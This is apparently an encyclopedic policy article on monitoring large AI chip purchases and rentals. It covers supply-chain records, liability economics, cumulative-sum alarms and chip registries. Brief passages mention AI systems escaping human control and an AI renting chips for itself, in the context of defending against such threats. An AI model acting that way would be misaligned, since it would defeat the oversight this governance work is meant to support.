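# Continuous monitoring of large AI compute acquisitions, with powers to intervene early

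## What a large compute acquisition is, and who can see it

Continuous monitoring of large AI compute acquisitions is a proposed form of oversight in which a public body, the standing monitor, would receive data on purchases and rentals of advanced AI chips as they happen. The monitor could hold a deal for a limited time, attach conditions to it or stop it before harm builds up, without waiting for a complaint or a proven violation. "Compute" means the computing capacity that companies use to train and run AI models. A compute acquisition is any purchase, lease or rental contract that gives a party control or use of AI chips, including chips rented from a data centre.

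In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, earned $107.6 billion in revenue from its data-centre business, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Almost all of that spending was recorded somewhere, but no single party holds all the records.

### One chip and the records it leaves

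Large US companies such as NVIDIA, AMD and Broadcom do most chip design, and Asian foundries (factories that make chips to other firms' designs) manufacture the chips (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*). The foundry and the designer both have a record of the order. The US government sees part of this information too, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, requires foundries to report every quarter on certain customers that design chips (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). The reports include know-your-customer information, which covers who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the goods.

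A packaging plant then joins the processor to its memory. TSMC of Taiwan dominates the packaging method that frontier AI chips need, and according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) it has no current rival at comparable scale or yield. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that since 19 November 2026 foundries and packagers have needed a US licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the designer has "approved" or "authorized" status. That check concerns the designer, and a foundry can count the chips it made for NVIDIA without knowing which data centre will run them.

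Server makers such as Supermicro, Dell and HPE combine the packaged chips with thousands of cheaper parts to build servers and racks. Carpinelli and colleagues consider this stage much harder to trace than the earlier ones because of the number of components. Assembly takes place in Asia, the United States and other countries close to the data centres, such as Mexico. Some buyers deal directly with NVIDIA or a server maker, and others go through a distributor. There are only a few major distributors (TD Synnex, Ingram Micro, Arrow Electronics), but they mostly supply resellers, which are numerous, small and spread across the world.

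NVIDIA's accounts separate direct customers, who buy from it, from indirect customers, who get its products through the direct ones. Three direct customers made up 21%, 17% and 16% of its revenue in the quarter to 26 April 2026. By the October quarter the top three shares were 14%, 11% and 11%, according to Libnanews' *Nvidia* (2026), which adds that NVIDIA does not identify the three. Any of them could be a server maker buying for a dozen other companies, so these percentages are poor evidence of who ends up with the chips. The geographical figures have a similar weakness, because they are based on where the customer has its headquarters and the chips may go elsewhere. NVIDIA's *Segment Information* for fiscal year 2026 estimates that 76% of the data-centre revenue from customers with headquarters in Taiwan was for end customers in the United States and Europe. NVIDIA evidently knows something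 about where its chips go after the first sale, but it publishes this only as an estimate for a whole region.

Shipments that cross a border leave better records. Before a shipment leaves the United States, the exporter or its freight forwarder must file the details electronically. BIS, the Census Bureau and the customs service can read the filing, but the public cannot. The seller also has a purchase order and a commercial invoice, and the carrier has a waybill or bill of lading that describes the contents and the parties. By comparing these records, an official could check that the quantity shipped matched the quantity licensed. BIS has the authority to do this, though Avellar and Grunewald find it unclear how systematically it does so.

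A sale inside the United States produces no export filing. Customers with US headquarters accounted for about 78% of NVIDIA's revenue in the April quarter. Some of the chips they bought went to data centres abroad, but a monitor that relied on export data alone would miss a large part of the market.

Once the chips reach a data centre, the operator may have receiving reports and an inventory by serial number, but US record-keeping rules do not require it to keep inventory logs. BIS did require these logs, along with reports twice a year, from foreign data centres it had approved in advance, but the November 2026 rule abolished that scheme. Otherwise, BIS holds a running total of what sellers have shipped to a buyer, which can differ from what is in the building today.

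Liability does little to fill the gap. NVIDIA and the server makers are not responsible for what happens after a reseller sells the chips on, unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert them. If a transaction shows warning signs, though, the seller must ask questions and may not deliberately avoid the answers. Foreign resellers are also liable under US law, but US authorities usually need the help of the reseller's own government to inspect its records.

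The last link is the customer who rents the compute. The data-centre operator has the best records of this use: cluster allocation logs, bills, and sometimes measurements of utilisation or power draw. Since November 2026, BIS has also expected exporters to obtain and keep records of a foreign data centre's checks on its customers, including whether those customers have Chinese or certain other foreign owners, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

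### Buying, leasing and renting

A company can get the use of ten thousand chips without ever owning one. The form it chooses decides which of these records exist.

| Form of acquisition | Who has the chips | Main record | Who holds the record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outright purchase | The buyer, or a data centre that hosts them | Invoice, shipping papers, any export filing | Seller, carrier, customs and export agencies |
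| Lease | The lessee, while the lessor keeps ownership | Lease contract, notes to the accounts | Lessor and lessee |
| Long-term capacity contract | The data-centre operator | Negotiated contract with committed spending | Operator and customer |
| Short rental | The data-centre operator | Bills by the chip-hour, allocation logs | Operator |
| Investment paid in computing credit | The investor's data centres | Investment agreement, then usage bills | Investor and AI developer |

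Leading AI developers commonly rent their computing capacity. According to Carpinelli and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic own no large data centres and buy capacity from cloud companies. Cloud companies publish hourly prices for small customers but negotiate large deals privately. In these deals, the customer commits to a minimum spend and may get dedicated capacity in return.

Remote access means renting chips and using them from a distance, so no chips are shipped to the customer. For years, BIS advised that the export rules did not cover this service because the provider sends the user no commodity, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the November rule as a significant departure from that position.

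Payment in computing credit is harder still to classify. An investor buys a stake in an AI developer and pays partly with use of its own data centres. The deal is formally financing, but it also allocates chips. Compute suppliers often invest in AI developers. Microsoft put more than $13 billion into OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, and Amazon has invested in Anthropic and is its primary cloud provider. A stake alone doesn't show that the investor paid in credit, so a monitor would have to read the contract. Chip designers invest as well. NVIDIA put $18.6 billion into private companies and infrastructure funds in the April quarter, some of it into AI model makers that may use its chips through the cloud.

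A commitment to acquire compute can come years before the capacity does, and may never produce any. NVIDIA expects to begin leases worth $32.4 billion, mostly for data centres, at various dates up to its fiscal year 2033. Libnanews reports that NVIDIA has conditional agreements worth up to $32 billion with companies that rent out computing power, and that some of these commitments may shrink or lapse if financing fails or the equipment never enters service. Counting signed contracts would therefore reveal acquisitions early but overstate the total, while waiting for delivery would make the count accurate but late.

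The other problem is double counting. If a cloud company buys 50,000 chips and an AI developer rents all of them, adding the two acquisitions together gives 100,000 chips when there are only 50,000. Whether the purchase or the rental matters depends on the harm in question.

### Units, with one conversion

Rules and proposals often use three units. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Total FLOP measures how much computation a training run uses, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. Total processing performance (TPP) is the US export rules' measure of a single chip's power. It is roughly the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. NVIDIA's H100, a common reference chip, peaks at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,824 (989 × 16). Aggregate TPP is the sum over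 a group of chips. An H100-equivalent expresses the performance of any mixture of chips as a number of H100s. Measured by TPP, a chip rated at 31,648 counts as two H100-equivalents.

The US rule of November 2026 uses a threshold of 12 million aggregate TPP. In H100s, and then in training time, that comes to:

- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips.
- 758 chips × 989 × 10¹² operations per second × 40% utilisation ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.
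- 10²⁵ FLOP, a large training run, ÷ 3.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second ≈ 33.35 million seconds, or about 386 days.

The second step is needed because chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. The 40% utilisation figure is an assumption; at 30%, the same run would take about 515 days. The last two steps use Avellar and Grunewald's formula for auditing cloud providers: peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips.

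Any trigger, meaning the quantity or pattern of acquisitions that obliges a monitor to look closer, has to account for the fact that an acquisition fixes the number of chips but not how long they will run or on what. The run above takes 39 days with 7,580 H100s and over a year with 758, and a developer could split it between several providers, each of whom would see only a fraction of it. A monitor can therefore know the capacity at the time of sale, but can learn the total FLOP only afterwards, from logs.

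### Three harms that call for different facts

People who want to watch compute acquisitions worry about different things. The facts that would reveal one harm can be useless for another.

Diversion is the movement of lawfully sold chips to a user or place that the rules forbid. The relevant facts are who ultimately owns the buyer, where the chips are delivered, and whether they are still there a year later. Order size is a weak guide because small orders through several resellers can add up. A barred company can also get the same computing power through remote access, without any chips being moved. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that in the mid-2020s, companies with headquarters in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but apparently could rent time on them in other countries. Shipping papers would have shown an ordinary sale to a data centre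 in Malaysia, for example, without identifying the company renting the chips.

Concentration means that a few buyers hold much of the computing capacity. It depends on each buyer's share of total supply, the length of its contracts, and any exclusive terms or ownership ties that keep others out. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, finds several layers of the AI supply chain highly concentrated and sees partnerships and exclusive arrangements becoming more common. Calculating a buyer's share requires knowing the total, so the monitor must have data on everyone's purchases, not only suspicious ones. Public figures provide only some of this data. "Hyperscale" customers, the very large cloud operators, accounted for $60.1 billion, or 56%, of NVIDIA's data-centre sales in the October quarter. But that figure combines several buyers, covers only one chip designer, and leaves out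 the chips that some of those buyers design for themselves.

The third worry, dangerous AI development, applies to any buyer, including a respectable domestic one with a small market share. Barnett and Scher (2025) give the starkest version in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, where they expect AI systems that far surpass human abilities to escape human control by default. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours building the means to halt frontier AI, and many who reject their forecast still worry about misuse. The relevant measure is how much compute one developer can combine in a single training run, and for how long. Acquisitions are informative because frontier training currently takes many thousands of advanced chips, though Barnett and Scher warn that this could change. Avellar and Grunewald also note that work on weapons of mass destruction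 may not need an exceptionally large amount of compute, in which case a trigger based on quantity would miss it.

Existing institutions are divided in a similar way. Competition authorities protect rivalry between firms. They review mergers and can act against agreements that restrict competition or against the abuse of a dominant position. According to the OECD, it is unresolved whether AI partnerships and long-term supply deals fall under merger control, the rules on anti-competitive agreements, or neither. Export agencies such as BIS keep controlled goods away from particular users, places and purposes, and have no general mandate over who dominates a domestic market. AI regulators, where they exist, deal with how developers build, test and release models. They care about compute mainly because it indicates who could train a powerful model.

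### Why compute is easier to watch than ideas

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, made the best-known case for using compute as a point of control. They compare it with data, algorithms and skilled people, the other ingredients of AI. A published algorithm is easy to copy, and withdrawing the original does not remove the copies. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. A chip, by contrast, is in one place, and two users cannot occupy it at the same time. Its owner can cut off a customer's access. Inspectors can count chips and look up their performance, but nobody has a good measure of a research team's talent. Large clusters are also conspicuous. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city, according to *An International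 Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on detectability, excludability and quantifiability, and no other input to AI scores as well. These ratings are judgements, not measurements. They also apply much more to large-scale training than to running a finished model, which can take comparatively few chips. A finished model can also be copied and spread like any other file.

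Most of the advantage comes from a fourth property, the concentration of the supply chain. In 2020 TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for chips made with the most advanced processes, and its production relies on extreme-ultraviolet machines that only ASML of the Netherlands makes. TSMC's dominance in advanced packaging concentrates the chain further. With so few factories, an authority that had their output figures would know roughly how many chips exist and could compare that total with what buyers declare. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes such a comparison, using several years of sales records from chip makers, distributors and server companies. It argues that even secret government projects have probably bought chips through channels that left a trace.

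That argument is plausible for chips from the Taiwanese factories, but it gets weaker with each resale, because the number of record-keepers grows and fewer of them answer to the same government. It would also weaken if production spread beyond Taiwan. The proposal's list of manufacturers includes Huawei, and a monitor in Washington could hardly count on seeing a Chinese chip maker's orders from Chinese data centres.

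## Theory: when acting before harm is better than acting after it

Intervening in an acquisition requires a justification beyond having a record of it. The law deals with much dangerous conduct ex post, after harm has occurred. The victim sues or the state brings a case, and the prospect of paying makes people careful beforehand. Ex ante control, such as a building permit or a hold on a chip delivery, applies before anyone is harmed. Economists have worked out conditions under which each approach works better, and applying them leads to different conclusions for diversion, concentration and dangerous AI development.

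### Liability against regulation

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (working paper 1983, published 1984), Shavell argues that the choice between lawsuits and safety rules depends on four factors: whether private parties or the regulator know more about the risk, whether the party that does harm could pay for it in full, whether that party could escape a suit, and what each system costs to run.

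Shavell put the first three into a formal model in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). A party spends an amount x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and an accident does harm h, which is larger for some parties than for others. Society would like each party to minimise x + p(x)h. But a party with assets y, which expects a suit with probability q, minimises this instead:

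x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Suppose a firm could do $10 billion of harm, has $2 billion in assets and has a 50% chance of avoiding a lawsuit. If the harm occurs, the firm can expect to pay $1 billion (0.5 × $2 billion), so it will take only as much care as a $1 billion harm would justify, a tenth of the real figure.

In Shavell's model, regulation falls short because the regulator cannot observe how much harm (h) any one party could cause, so it sets a single standard based on the average risk. Low-risk parties then take too much care and high-risk parties too little. Regulation still does better than liability when the probability of suit (q) or the parties' assets (y) are low enough, or when the parties pose similar risks. Using both is usually better still, because the threat of a suit leads riskier parties to exceed the standard, which lets the regulator set a lower standard for everyone.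 If q or y is very low, though, the threat leads no one to exceed the standard, and liability adds nothing.

This model assumes that the regulator lacks information about individual buyers, which continuous monitoring would change. With data on each buyer, the regulator could set stricter conditions for riskier ones, which is a reason to prefer monitoring to applying the same rule to every buyer. But acquisition records show how much compute was bought and who owns it much better than they show what it will be used for.

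Shavell had accidents and pollution in mind. Applied to compute acquisitions, his conditions come out roughly like this:

| Condition | Diversion | Concentration | Dangerous AI development |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who knows more about the risk | The reseller knows its real customer; the agency can compare several sellers' filings | Each buyer knows its own contracts; an authority could add them all up | The developer knows its plans, but may misjudge the danger |
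| Can the injurer pay? | Rarely, if it is a small reseller or a shell company | Usually | Not for a catastrophe |
| Can it escape suit? | Often, by staying abroad or dissolving | It can't hide, but its victims may not sue | Yes, if nobody can trace the harm to one model |
| Cost of acting early | Moderate for exports, high along the resale chain | Low for counting, high for judging effects | Low while few developers train the largest models |

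The argument for early action applies best to diversion. NVIDIA and the large server makers are seldom liable for what a reseller does, so liability falls mostly on the resellers, which often have little to lose and are the hardest to deter.

The case for acting after harm is stronger for market concentration, because the buyers are among the richest companies in the world and cannot disappear. Its weakness is that q, the probability that victims sue, may be low. Shavell observes that victims may not sue when a harm is widely dispersed, as it would be among start-ups that never got their chips and customers who paid slightly more for computing time. A competition authority can raise q by bringing the case for them, without having to put purchases on hold. An authority that collects every buyer's data also knows the market total, which no single buyer does. Similarly, the regulator in Shavell's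 extended model knows a factor common to all the parties that they don't know themselves, and can raise the standard when they underestimate the risk.

Whether it is better to act before or after harm from dangerous AI development depends on the size of the harm. If a model helps criminals steal a few million dollars, a large developer can pay, and liability combined with a modest regulatory standard should work. If the harm exceeds everything the developer owns, liability gives it too little incentive to take care, even if a lawsuit is certain, because it can lose no more than its assets. Shavell notes that this can be true even of large firms. Liability could not be enforced at all after human extinction, which Barnett and Scher consider a risk.

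Administrative cost is a reason against early action in all three columns. A monitor has to process every notified deal, while courts spend money only on the cases that reach them, usually after something has gone wrong.

Judges and regulators also make mistakes. Schwartzstein and Shleifer model both kinds of error and find that regulation can still improve outcomes. Replacing lawsuits with regulation may even be efficient when an activity's value to society exceeds the expected harm from too few precautions. A chip monitor could apply this idea by letting buyers rely on its clearance in any later legal case. Honest data-centre builders would value that protection, but it would also cover a front company that had obtained clearance with false papers.

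### Choices that cannot be undone

In Shavell's model, each party chooses its level of care only once. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered decisions made over time, using the example of an authority deciding whether to allow development of a wild area. The authority can preserve the area now and develop it later, but it can't develop the area now and restore it later. If the authority expects to learn more about the area's value, preservation is worth something extra because it keeps both choices open. Arrow and Fisher called this extra worth quasi-option value, and it exists even if the authority is not averse to risk.

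The same reasoning works for a chip deal. Suppose approval brings a benefit of $10 million this year. Next year the deal will bring either a further benefit of $20 million, with a probability of 60%, or harm of $30 million. The expected values, in millions of dollars, are:

| Situation | Approve now | Wait a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The authority learns nothing by waiting | 10 + 12 − 12 = 10 | 0 |
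| It learns which outcome is coming, and approval is final | 10 + 12 − 12 = 10 | 12 |
| It learns which outcome is coming, and can cancel the deal | 10 + 12 = 22 | 12 |

Waiting is better only in the middle row, where the authority will learn something and cannot reverse an approval.

Chips that have reached a barred military laboratory belong in that row, because US officials cannot retrieve them. A rental is closer to the bottom row. The provider can cut off access the day the monitor discovers who the customer is, so there is less reason to delay the contract. However, cutting off access does not recover a model that the customer has already trained and copied elsewhere.

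It is less clear whether market concentration is better prevented or corrected afterwards. An authority can order a company to give up an exclusive contract, but this helps little if the company's rivals have already closed. Zheng (2025), in *Antitrust in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, reports a concern that late intervention could fail to stop AI markets from tipping towards a few winners, as earlier digital markets did. Zheng also gives a reason to doubt the parallel, which is that a social network becomes more useful as more people join, while ChatGPT users gain little directly from each other. Even without that effect, new entrants may struggle because large technology companies have an advantage in their control of data and computing power.

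David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described the timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is cheap to change, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He advised favouring choices that remain easy to correct, since prediction would often fail.

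Collingridge's dilemma makes Arrow and Fisher's argument harder to apply, because a hold has quasi-option value only if the monitor learns something during it. A hold can help the monitor detect diversion, since a few weeks of checking may reveal false information about the buyer's owners, delivery address or bank. But the monitor can learn almost nothing about a model that nobody has trained yet by holding ten thousand chips in a warehouse. Approving the delivery on condition that the developer reports its large training runs would probably produce more information about dangerous AI development than a hold.

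### The cost of blocking a harmless deal

The best-known case for restraint comes from Frank Easterbrook's 1984 article *The Limits of Antitrust*. Manne and Wright (2009), in *The Limits of Antitrust in the New Economy*, trace the error-cost framework in competition law to it and set out its two premises. One is that mistakes are inevitable, because conduct that helps competition is hard to tell from conduct that harms it. The other is that a false positive (condemning harmless conduct) does more harm than a false negative (letting harmful conduct pass). A monopolist's high prices attract new rivals, so the market eventually corrects a false negative, but nothing similar corrects a bad ruling.

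Baker (2015), in *Taking the Error Out of Error Cost Analysis*, accepts decision theory as a neutral method but rejects the assumptions that conservative scholars put into it. He argues that they exaggerate the frequency and importance of false positives, understate both for false negatives, and overstate the cost of antitrust rules.

For compute, the dispute depends on whether the market would correct a regulator's mistaken failure to act. It might correct concentration, because high rental prices encourage firms to build more data centres or design rival chips, though both take years. It tends to make diversion worse, because a profitable smuggling route attracts more smugglers. Market forces also cannot undo the release of a dangerous model. Easterbrook was writing about competition law, and his premise that markets correct such mistakes applies poorly to diversion and dangerous models.

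His false positive was also a court ruling that would bind later cases. A hold with a fixed end date does less damage, provided it ends on that date. But reviews of computing deals and chip exports have sometimes run for many months, and a company waiting for its chips may run out of money before the review ends.

Arrow and Fisher would have an authority delay approval, while Easterbrook would have it delay intervention. Both worry about lasting mistakes, but they disagree about whether wrongful approval or wrongful intervention is the one that lasts. The answer depends on the harm and the form of the deal. An outright export to an unfamiliar reseller is a good candidate for a hold. Approval with a right to reopen the decision looks better for a domestic cloud contract that raises only a competition concern.

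### Noticing that a buyer has changed

A monitor that means to act early needs a rule for deciding when a buyer's behaviour has changed. The obvious rule is a limit on each order, which a buyer can avoid by ordering more often. Factory inspectors had a similar difficulty with machines that drift slowly out of adjustment, where no single part looks wrong. The statistician E. S. Page published a solution in 1954, the cumulative-sum rule:

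S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k), with S_0 = 0, and an alarm when S_t exceeds h

Here x_t is the number of chips a buyer acquires in month t. SAS's *XCHART Statement*, a manual page for statistical software, calls k the reference value and h the decision interval. Each month the monitor adds any chips the buyer acquired above k to the sum. Months below k reduce the sum, but never to less than zero, so once it reaches zero, further quiet months don't offset later purchases.

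Set k at 1,500 and h at 4,000, and take a buyer who moves from 1,000 chips a month to 3,000:

| Month | Chips acquired | S_t |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the change | 1,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 4,500 (alarm) |

A limit of 5,000 chips per order would never trigger an alarm, even though this buyer now acquires 36,000 chips a year. The cumulative sum detects the change in the third month. By then the buyer has 9,000 new chips, unless x_t counts signed orders instead of deliveries. At 40% utilisation, 9,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 33 days.

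A per-order limit resembles a Shewhart chart, which compares each observation with a threshold and ignores earlier ones. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates how much earlier observations can help. In its simulation, random numbers have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the average rises to 0.1 after 500 observations. The change isn't visible in the raw numbers, but the cumulative sum detects it 60 observations later with a threshold of 2. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner, but would also have raised a false alarm at observation 112.

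The same trade-off applies to chips. If h is lowered to 2,000, the alarm comes in the second month, but a buyer who normally takes 1,000 chips and once takes 4,000 will also set it off. Raising h to 8,000 delays detection of the real change until the sixth month.

Page judged his rule by two averages, according to *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), a review of the statistician T. L. Lai's work. One is the time to a false alarm when nothing has changed, and the other is the time to detection when the change is there from the start. Later theory links the two. When false alarms are rare, the average delay is approximately

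|log α| ÷ D

where α is the rate of false alarms and D measures how different the new pattern is from the old one. Because of the logarithm, fewer false alarms cost less delay than one might expect. Going from one false alarm per buyer every 100 months to one every 1,000 makes the delay about half as long again. For a monitor with 1,000 buyers on its books, that is a fall from ten false alarms a month to one.

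Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that Page's rule comes close to the shortest possible worst-case delay in detecting a change for a given rate of false alarms, and George Moustakides proved in 1986 that it achieves that minimum exactly. Both results assume independent observations and known patterns before and after the change. *Change, dependence, and discovery* adds that the rule stays close to optimal for many kinds of dependent data when false alarms are rare.

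Chip purchases strain these assumptions in ways that matter more than the mathematics of dependence:

- A buyer who knows k can stay below it. Three related companies that each take 1,400 chips a month acquire 4,200 between them and never raise an alarm, so the monitor has to add up purchases by ultimate owner.
- The settings favour certain changes. If monthly purchases follow a normal distribution with a constant spread, the best k is halfway between the old average and the new one. A k of 1,500 is therefore tuned to a move from 1,000 to 2,000, and even that takes nine months to detect.
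- Ordinary growth looks like a change. Take a buyer who starts at 1,000 H100-equivalents a month and expands 2.5 times a year, in line with recent worldwide sales. It would set off the alarm in the thirteenth month for doing nothing unusual. The monitor would need to raise k as the market grows.

The per-order limit is still useful for catching a single large order. One order of 5,400 chips from a buyer who normally takes 1,000 would exceed the limit but leave the cumulative sum at 3,900, just short of an alarm. Xie and colleagues note that a Shewhart chart gives the best chance of catching a change at the moment it happens. That makes it sensible to use one alongside a rule that accumulates evidence slowly.

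### Rare harms and false alarms

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms if the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose a monitor receives notice of 10,000 deals a year, of which 20 are harmful. Its test catches 90% of harmful deals and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones:

- 20 × 90% = 18 true alarms, with 2 harmful deals missed.
- 9,980 × 5% = 499 false alarms.
- 18 ÷ (18 + 499) ≈ 3.5% of flagged deals are harmful.

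An official who holds every flagged deal will be wrong about 28 times for each time she is right (499 ÷ 18 ≈ 27.7). Her policy does more good than harm only if a correct hold prevents, on average, more than about 28 times the harm a mistaken one causes. That condition seems easy to meet for chips on their way to a weapons programme, but not for a cloud contract that might raise prices a little.

These results depend on the assumption that 20 of the 10,000 deals are harmful. If 200 were harmful, the same test would give 180 true alarms and 490 false ones, and more than a quarter of the flagged deals would be harmful. An agency can estimate the number of deals that involve diversion from past cases, although it will miss the smugglers it never caught. Nobody has a comparable record for dangerous AI development.

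The usual remedy is to keep the first test simple and hold only the deals that also fail a second. If the second test has the same error rates and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, about 16 harmful deals and 25 harmless ones remain. Around 39% of holds would then be justified, but the tests would miss nearly four harmful deals instead of two. Assuming unrelated mistakes is optimistic, because convincing ownership papers might well get a front company through both tests. Banks have long dealt with false alarms when screening payments for money laundering.

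### What delay costs

Every extra check takes time, and the largest AI data centres grow quickly. Pilz and colleagues estimated in April 2025 that the computing power of leading AI supercomputers was growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. *Largest AI Data Center* gives a later estimate, for whichever site was the largest at each date, of 3.3 a year, or a doubling every seven months. This later estimate is based on only 10 noisy observations.

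A rough check gives a similar answer. Epoch AI is a research organisation that estimates data-centre capacity from satellite images and permits. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put the leading sites at about 100,000 H100-equivalents in mid-2024 and forecast 1.4 million for the largest in 2026. That is a 14-fold increase over two to two and a half years, or growth of 2.9 to 3.7 times a year.

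At these rates, the capacity of the largest site grows as follows while a review goes on:

| Length of review | At 3.3 times a year | At 2.5 times a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | +10% | +8% |
| 3 months | +35% | +26% |
| 6 months | +82% | +58% |
| 12 months | +230% | +150% |

If the buyer already has chips, delaying a decision gives it time to add more. After a year's investigation, the cluster could be more than three times as large as it was when the authority first became concerned.

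If the monitor has stopped the delivery, the delay harms an honest buyer. Suppose the buyer ordered enough chips to match the largest site in the world. After a one-month hold, its new cluster would have about 91% of the capacity of the largest site at that time. After a six-month hold, it would have 55%. Long holds therefore make false positives much more harmful, and Easterbrook's argument gets stronger with every month of review.

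Worldwide sales of computing power appear to be growing more slowly than the largest sites. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in October 2026 that the computing power sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Epoch AI puts the 2023 rate at roughly 6 times and finds no statistically significant evidence of a further slowdown. If the largest site grows 3.3 times a year while sales grow 2.5 times, its size relative to a quarter's sales rises by about a third each year. That would be a warning sign of concentration, but with 10 noisy observations, the gap between the two rates could be due to chance.

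A monitor that hears about a deal early can review it while the data centre is being built. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest data centres take a little under two years to go from empty land to operation. A three-month review that started when the builder applied for a permit or signed for the chips could finish without delaying anyone. If the monitor heard about the deal only when the chips were ready to ship, the same review would leave a finished building empty for three months.

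## Design studies: how a standing monitor would work

An early review requires prompt notice of the deal and a record of the compute the buyer already has. Researchers have proposed most of the mechanisms for this, but separately and for different purposes. Some wanted tighter export controls, and others wanted a worldwide halt to the development of more capable AI.

### Four sources of data

The central record would be a chip registry, an official list of who owns each advanced chip and where it is. Researchers have proposed versions since at least 2023, and Sastry and colleagues included an international registry among their policy options in February 2024, although they disagreed about which options were desirable. In the basic design from Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), chip owners and data-centre operators would tell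 a central regulator which chips they have and where, and every sale would require an update with the new owner and location. Scher and Thiergart think a government could set this up in less than a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates registries as feasible in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen facilities made chips at the relevant level of precision in 2023.

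In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose giving each chip a cryptographic identifier at the factory and logging its serial number, past owners, declared use and every transfer in a central database. They acknowledge that factories make millions of these chips a year and that the chips are easy to carry, so the system would have to be largely automatic.

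Sales reports are the second source. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a registry for the United States and its allies in which producers, sellers and resellers report each transfer of a chip until it is destroyed. It argues that these companies are sophisticated enough to do so, which is easy to believe of NVIDIA and the big distributors but harder to believe of the small resellers further down the chain, where diversion is more likely.

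The third source is cloud companies' checks on their customers. Egan and Heim (2023) recommended in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that the US government make providers verify large customers, keep records, look for fraud and report anyone who fits an official high-risk profile. Customers would have to be legal entities, which would also make it harder for an AI system to rent chips for itself. At the time, US providers had no duty to verify customers before giving them advanced AI compute. BIS's rule of November 2026 has since put part of the idea into practice in the US.

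Scher and Thiergart suggest registering any data centre that draws more than one megawatt, enough for about 1,000 H100s. Their definition includes buildings that have no AI chips yet but could house them later. They expect thousands or tens of thousands of sites to qualify.

With all four sources, the monitor can do a stock count:

chips at the last declaration + deliveries − transfers out − certified destruction = chips that should be there

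If a site had 8,000 chips, received 2,400, sold 300 and destroyed 100, it should now have 10,000. An operator who declares 9,600 must account for the other 400. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would count broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction, so an operator could not explain the gap just by saying the chips broke. States would have 120 days to submit their first registers and would update them at least every 90 days. A monitor meant to stop deliveries would also need the sales reports as they come in, because a quarterly count alone would be too slow.

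### Finding one buyer behind several names

To add up purchases by ultimate owner, the monitor has to work out which buyers are connected. It would start with company registration numbers and declared owners, then compare directors, addresses, bank accounts and delivery sites.

Some matches are much better evidence than others. Suppose that 60% of related companies share an address, but so do 2% of unrelated ones, because many small firms use the same office-services provider. A shared address then multiplies the odds of a real connection by 30. Suppose also that half of related companies pay from the same bank account, compared with 0.1% of unrelated ones. A shared account multiplies the odds by 500. If only one pair of buyers in 10,000 is related to begin with, and the two clues are independent, the results are:

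- Shared address only: 30 ÷ 10,000, or a probability of about 0.3%.
- Shared address and bank account: 30 × 500 ÷ 10,000 = 1.5 to 1, or a probability of about 60%.

The first result isn't worth a letter. The second justifies asking the companies who owns them, but a refusal would need better proof.

Once the monitor has linked the companies, it should assign chips to a parent company based on control, not on its share of profits. If a parent owns 60% of a subsidiary that owns 60% of a third company, the parent receives 36% of the third company's profits but can direct the use of all of that company's chips. To avoid double counting, the monitor also needs separate totals for chips owned and chips used.

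The cumulative-sum rule adds up purchases over time, but rentals need a different unit. Egan and Heim would set their threshold in total operations, which providers can calculate from the chip-hours they bill. At 40% utilisation, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours. A customer could complete the run by buying 1.75 million hours from each of four providers, staying well below that total at each one. Egan and Heim propose that providers cooperate with each other and with the government, and they ask for official guidance on what antitrust law lets providers share. If a monitor received each provider's totals and added them up, competitors would not have to exchange customer lists.

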